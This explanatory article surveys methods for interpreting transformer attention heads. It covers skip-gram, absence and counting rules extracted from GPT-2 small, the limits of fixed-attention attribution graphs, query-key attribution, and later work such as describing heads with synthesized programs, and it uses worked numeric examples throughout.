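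The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and it is active on a token if the sum for that token includes it. One feature might be active on Canadian cities and another at the end of web addresses.

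### Why a token can raise or lower an average

An attention head gives each token up to the current one a score, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is what it contributes. The value is a list of numbers, but if we only care about one output feature, we can reduce it to a single number. The head's output is then a weighted average of the values, with weights that depend on the scores:

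output = Σ e^(sᵢ)·vᵢ / Σ e^(sᵢ)

Suppose a background token has a score of 0 and a value of 0, token m has a score of 2 and a value of 0.3, and token k has a score of 2 and a value of 1. Then m and k each get e² (about 7.39) times as much attention as the background token.

| Tokens present | Output |
|---|---|
| background | 0 |
| background, m | 0.26 |
| background, k | 0.88 |
| background, k, m | 0.61 |

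Adding m to the background raises the output from 0 to 0.26, but adding it when k is present lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.61. If the tokens already there have an average value of A and a total weight of W, adding a token with value v and weight w gives:

new output = A + (v − A)·w / (W + w)

The fraction w / (W + w) is between 0 and 1, so the new token raises the output only if its value is above the current average. The effect of m reverses because the tokens share a fixed total of attention, and m takes some of it from k. The reversals in earlier sections came from paths of opposite sign, but none of the values here is negative.

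This can make the worst-case test accept a false rule. Suppose a feature is on when the output is at least 0.7, and the rule says the feature is on whenever k is present. If we label m as positive because it raised the output of the background, the test leaves m out, gets 0.88 and accepts the rule. But the output is 0.61 when k and m are both present, so the rule is false.

For a single head, we can repair the test by comparing each value with the threshold instead of with zero. The output is at least t exactly when:

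Σ e^(sᵢ)·(vᵢ − t) ≥ 0

Each token now has its own term, whose sign depends only on whether the token's value is above the threshold t. When t is 0.7, k contributes 2.22, the background −0.7 and m −2.96, so adding m can turn the feature off but never on. If t were 0.2, adding m could turn it on but never off.

In the first layer, this makes the worst-case test exact for one head and a given final token, because the score and value at each position depend only on the token at that position. In later layers, earlier heads have mixed information from different tokens, so changing one token can change the scores and values of other tokens.

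### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

Friedman and colleagues calculate scores and values for features instead of whole tokens. They call a feature of the current token a query feature and a feature of a token it might attend to a key feature. For a query feature q and a key feature k, the head's weights give two numbers:

- attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k, which measures how strongly a token with q attends to a token with k
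- value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u, which measures how strongly k promotes the output feature when it gets attention

Here d_q and d_k are the directions of the two features, u is the direction that detects the output feature, and W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's weight matrices. To get the score between two tokens, we multiply each attn-score by the activations of its two features and add up the results for all pairs of features. To get a token's value, we multiply each value-score by the activation of its feature on that token and add up the results.

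The simplest rule is a skip-gram, such as "[Canadian city] … speaks → English". The key feature is active on an earlier token, the query feature is active on "speaks", and other words can come between the two tokens. Both scores are high, so the pattern promotes the output feature.

An absence rule describes a pattern that suppresses the output feature, such as "[Montreal] … speaks ↛ English". In such a pattern, the query feature attends strongly to a key feature that has a low value-score. An output feature can have both an absence rule for Montreal and a rule that activates it after Canadian cities, so that it is active after Canadian cities other than Montreal.

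Counting rules depend on how often a pattern occurs. Suppose the first token of a text has an attention score of 2 and a value of 0, and each occurrence of "games" has a score of 0 and a value of 1. With n occurrences, the output is n/(n + 7.39), which is 0.12, 0.21, 0.29 and 0.35 for one to four occurrences. If the feature turns on when the output is at least 0.25, the rule is "at least 3 occurrences of 'games'", which resembles the M-of-N rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted in the 1990s.

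Friedman and colleagues found a feature in the first layer of a real model that behaves roughly like this. The table gives four of the texts that activate it most strongly.

| Subject of text | Occurrences of "games" | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Girls who play video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| Bugs in old games | 3 | 0.63 |
| Games for smartwatches | 2 | 0.58 |
| Close sports results | 2 | 0.51 |

The activation rises with the count, but the last two texts have the same count and different activations, so other words must matter too. Friedman and colleagues present only a few isolated examples of counting rules and don't estimate how common they are.

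The output can also depend on which of two counts is larger. If an opening bracket has a value of 1 and a closing bracket a value of −1, and both have the same score, the output is positive only when there are more opening brackets than closing ones, so the presence of either kind does not by itself determine the result.

### How well do skip-gram rules describe GPT-2?

The model in these experiments is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of every head, and took the input features from an existing autoencoder with 24,576. Each output feature could therefore depend on about 604 million pairs of query and key features. They narrowed these down in three steps:

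1. Take the 100 key features with the highest value-scores.
2. For each one, take the 100 query features with the highest attn-scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring on a small set of texts how sensitive the output feature is to each pair.

The top pairs become a list of skip-grams. The list predicts that the output feature is active if at least one pair matches. A pair matches when the current token has the query feature and that token or an earlier one has the key feature. Adding an earlier token can create a match but can't remove one, so the predictions are monotonic in the tokens present, although the head itself is not.

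To test the lists, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features from each head, or 14,400 in total. For each feature, they collected the 100 prefixes (the text up to some token) that activated it most and 100 random prefixes that did not activate it, though their appendix gives 150 of each. They kept half of the prefixes for evaluation and measured precision, the share of predicted activations that were real, and recall, the share of real activations that the list predicted.

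Longer lists fitted better, and about 100 skip-grams were enough to describe most features well. Ranking pairs by sensitivity gave higher recall with short lists but lower precision. Features in later layers needed more skip-grams and still had worse results. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the input features aren't necessarily the best units for describing what attention does.

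Some features are very simple. A single skip-gram, "If" followed later by "then", explains most of the behaviour that Friedman and colleagues observed in one first-layer feature. Another feature, active in texts about cars, needs a longer list of skip-grams, which pair an earlier "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with a later word such as "sober", "cruise" or "accelerate". This list is still easy to read because any one of its skip-grams is enough to activate the feature.

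These results probably overstate how reliable the rules are. A list that never predicts an activation gets a precision of 1 by definition, which inflates the precision of very short lists. The evaluation also compares the strongest activations with random inactive prefixes, which rarely resemble them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this favours recall over precision, because the sample contains few of the near misses that would expose a false rule.

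Using equal numbers of active and inactive prefixes also raises precision. If a list matches 90% of active prefixes and 5% of inactive ones, its precision on the balanced sample is about 95%. But if the feature is active on only one token in a thousand in ordinary text, the list's precision on that text will be below 2%.

### Tokens that suppress a feature

The ranking starts from key features with high value-scores, so it can't find absence rules. Friedman and colleagues search for those separately. For each output feature, they take the key feature k with the highest value-score and the query feature q that attends to it most strongly. They then look for a distractor, a third feature k′ that has a negative value-score and gets a higher attn-score from q than k does.

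Friedman and colleagues describe the share of features with a distractor as over a fourth in the abstract, over a third in the introduction and a majority in the results. The appendix, which gives the share for each layer, largely explains the differences. Distractors become more common in higher layers, and the two lower figures describe the first layer, while the majority refers to the whole model. They don't explain why the abstract and introduction give different figures for the first layer, but both figures are minimums, so they are compatible.

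Finding a distractor is weak evidence that it matters, because the search covers 24,576 input features and may find one that never occurs in the same text as k. Friedman and colleagues therefore checked real texts. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram also contained its distractor, depending on the layer. On average, the output feature was less active in those examples.

They also tested distractors directly in the first layer. For each distractor, they found the token that activates it most, then added copies of that token to the start of texts that contained the skip-gram. The average activation of the output feature fell as they added more copies. This is better evidence than comparing existing texts, which might differ in other ways, although adding tokens at the start also shifts the position of all the tokens that follow.

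The search can miss suppression too. It checks only one pair of features per output feature, and it requires the distractor's value-score to be negative. Token m in the earlier example has a positive value, so it wouldn't count as a distractor, even though it lowers the output from 0.88 to 0.61.

One first-layer feature is usually active at the end of web addresses. Its main skip-gram is "://" followed by "com", and it is active on "http://video.cnbc.com" but not on "http://twitter.com".

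| Earlier token | Value-score | Attn-score from "com" |
|---|---|---|
| :// | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| twitter | −0.007 | 0.097 |

The token "twitter" lowers the output mostly by taking attention away from "://", because its value-score is too close to zero to lower the output much by itself. If the two key features are equally active and the activations of the query and key features multiply to 100, the attention scores are 7.9 for "://" and 9.7 for "twitter", so "twitter" gets about six times as much attention. If no other token gets any attention, the output per unit of activation falls from 0.119 to 0.011. It would still fall to 0.017 if the value-score of "twitter" were exactly zero.

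Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or by asking a language model to summarise them. For this feature, they would see a list of web addresses and conclude that it detects the end of a web address. Addresses containing "twitter" wouldn't be on the list, because "twitter" suppresses the feature. No one could notice the omission, since a short list of texts leaves out almost every word in the language. The scores reveal the exception because they include features that never appear in the strongest examples.

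The rule "'://' followed by 'com' activates the feature" is not strictly true, because "http://twitter.com" is a counterexample. We could add the condition that "twitter" is absent, but there might still be other counterexamples. To prove the longer rule, we would need to check every token that could take attention away from "://". Friedman and colleagues measure how well their rules fit and don't try to prove them.

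### Why the rules remain approximate

The rules simplify the head, partly by using one feature for each token in a skip-gram. The attention score adds up many pairs of features, and some can cancel others. In an example from Friedman and colleagues, "then" attends to "If", but a second pair of features lowers the score when "If" occurs much earlier in the text, so whether the feature is active depends on the balance between the two pairs.

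A skip-gram also uses a single feature to represent both what attracts attention and what promotes the output. But a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and activate an output feature only if that token is an adjective. A rule for this head needs both features of the token, because the position determines the attention score and the adjective determines the value.

The lists treat each input feature as either active or inactive, much as decompositional methods treat hidden units as fully on or off. But the sizes of the score and the value depend on how strongly the input features are active, so a pair of weakly active features can match a skip-gram but contribute too little to activate the output feature.

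Only the 12 heads in the first layer read tokens directly, so only their rules can be written directly in words. For a head in a later layer, we have to replace each input feature with rules from earlier layers, which can produce longer patterns such as "[a] … [b] … [c] → d". These rules are incomplete because Friedman and colleagues ignore the MLP layers in between. They also have no formal description of the output features, so we still need examples to interpret them.

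The evidence also comes from one small model, with autoencoders trained on sequences of only 64 tokens. Suppression might be more common in longer texts, because attention is divided among more tokens.

### Graphs that hold attention fixed

Other researchers describe the MLP layers but don't explain attention. They use a transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer using features, only a few of which are active at once. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) work backwards from an active feature, calculating at each step how much an earlier transcoder feature or attention head contributed to it.

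In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use transcoders whose features can affect several later layers. They draw attribution graphs, which show how the active features influenced each other and the output for one text. They hold attention fixed at the weights the model used on that text. The influence of one feature on another is then linear, so the contributions add up. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that one forward and one backward run are enough to find and evaluate a circuit when influences are linear.

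However, holding attention fixed can give an input the wrong sign. In the earlier example with all three tokens, k and m each get about 47% of the attention. The fixed weights give m a contribution of 0.47 × 0.3 = +0.14. But removing m raises the output from 0.61 to 0.88, so its real effect is −0.27. The graph correctly divides the actual output among the inputs, but it doesn't predict the output without m, because removing m would change the attention weights.

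For the same reason, a fixed-attention graph would show "twitter" making a tiny contribution in "http://twitter.com", although its presence is the main reason the feature is inactive. An inactive feature wouldn't normally appear in the graph.

### Explaining where attention goes

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extend attribution graphs to explain attention. They write that the earlier graphs were useless for many prompts because they didn't explain why a head attended to a particular token, which was the crux of the computation. For example, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", but the earlier graph explained only that the model had attended to "Sally".

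Their method, query-key attribution, splits an attention score into a sum of products, each involving one query feature and one key feature, plus bias and error terms. Friedman and colleagues use the same decomposition, but query-key attribution applies it to one text at a time. A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to each link in the graph.

In the "Sally" example, the important heads attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead. To get this result, they had to remove the features in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads normally compensate. The effect of an input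 through one head can therefore depend on what other heads do.

Another example is closer to exclusive-or. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found two sets of heads that compare the colour with the fruit:

| Colour in the question | Effect on "concordance" heads' attention to "banana" | Effect on "discordance" heads' attention to "banana" | Answer |
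|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | raises score | lowers score | Yes |
| red | lowers score | raises score | No |

The first set activates features for plausible statements and the second activates features for mismatches. Presumably "red" would count towards "Yes" if the question were about a strawberry. Neither the colour nor the fruit always favours the same answer, because the heads respond to whether the two match. A test that labelled "red" as evidence for "No" would work for bananas and fail for strawberries.

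To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the input to these heads, without changing the text. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums. In "18+5=23", they responded to a feature for numbers that differ by five, and the signs of its contributions reversed when the 5 became a 6.

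Query-key attribution explains a token's attention score, but the share of attention the token gets also depends on the scores of other tokens. In the earlier example, k has a score of 2 whether or not m is present, so the attributions for k stay the same. But adding m lowers k's share of the attention from 88% to 47%. Kamath and colleagues can find such effects by inspecting the attributions for other tokens, but they cannot yet pick out the important ones automatically. Friedman and colleagues' search for distractors does this for one simple kind of suppression, so the two methods complement each other.

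To trace attention, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer. If links crossed several layers, the number of possible routes through attention heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers crossed. But with this method, the links through MLP layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the particular text being analyzed.

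### Work since 2025

Circuit tracing still commonly treats attention as fixed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the Circuit Tracer method as replacing the MLP layers while keeping the model's own attention patterns. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies circuit tracing to an image generator and also treats attention as constant, calling the explanation of attention "a separate, harder problem". Some tools now make attention interpretable too, such as Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, whose graphs of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, include attention components developed by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

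Whether short rules can describe attention depends partly on how many pairs of features matter. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calculates query-key coefficients for features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and finds that few are large. In one example text, one pair was much stronger than all the others. This is encouraging for rule extraction, but a sparse set of scores can still produce suppression, because more attention to one token leaves less for the others.

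The choice of features also matters. One problem Friedman and colleagues identified is that features trained to reconstruct hidden states may not be the best ones for describing attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) might help with this, because it finds features for attention without training an autoencoder.

Another option is to train the model further so that its heads attend to fewer tokens, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does. Accounting for 90% of the influence between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2. As with networks trained to be monotonic, rules extracted from the sparse model may be false for the original.

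In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) describe attention heads with short Python programs instead of rules. They give a language model a summary of where a head attends in some simple stories, and prompt it to write a program that predicts the attention from the text alone. A program can count words or make an exception when a certain word is present, so it can express all three rule types above.

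Hayes and colleagues measured the overlap between predicted and real attention by adding up the smaller of the two weights for every pair of tokens, then dividing by the sum of the larger ones. They chose the best program for each head from all those written for the same model, and got average scores of 69% for GPT-2 small, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. If both sets of weights add up to 1 for each token, a score of 69% means that about 82% of the predicted attention matches the real attention.

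They also replaced the heads' own attention in the models with the programs. When they replaced a quarter of the heads, starting with those the programs fitted best, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by as little as 16%. With programs from the wrong category, it rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5% to 10% of heads replaced.

But many of the best-fitting heads mainly attend to the first token and may contribute little to the model's output. In TinyLlama, deleting heads did no more harm than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. In GPT-2 and Llama, replacing heads increased perplexity less than deleting them at every level tested, which is better evidence that the programs capture something useful. A program that matches a head on most texts may still miss a rare distractor, and neither the overlap score nor the average perplexity would reveal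 the error.
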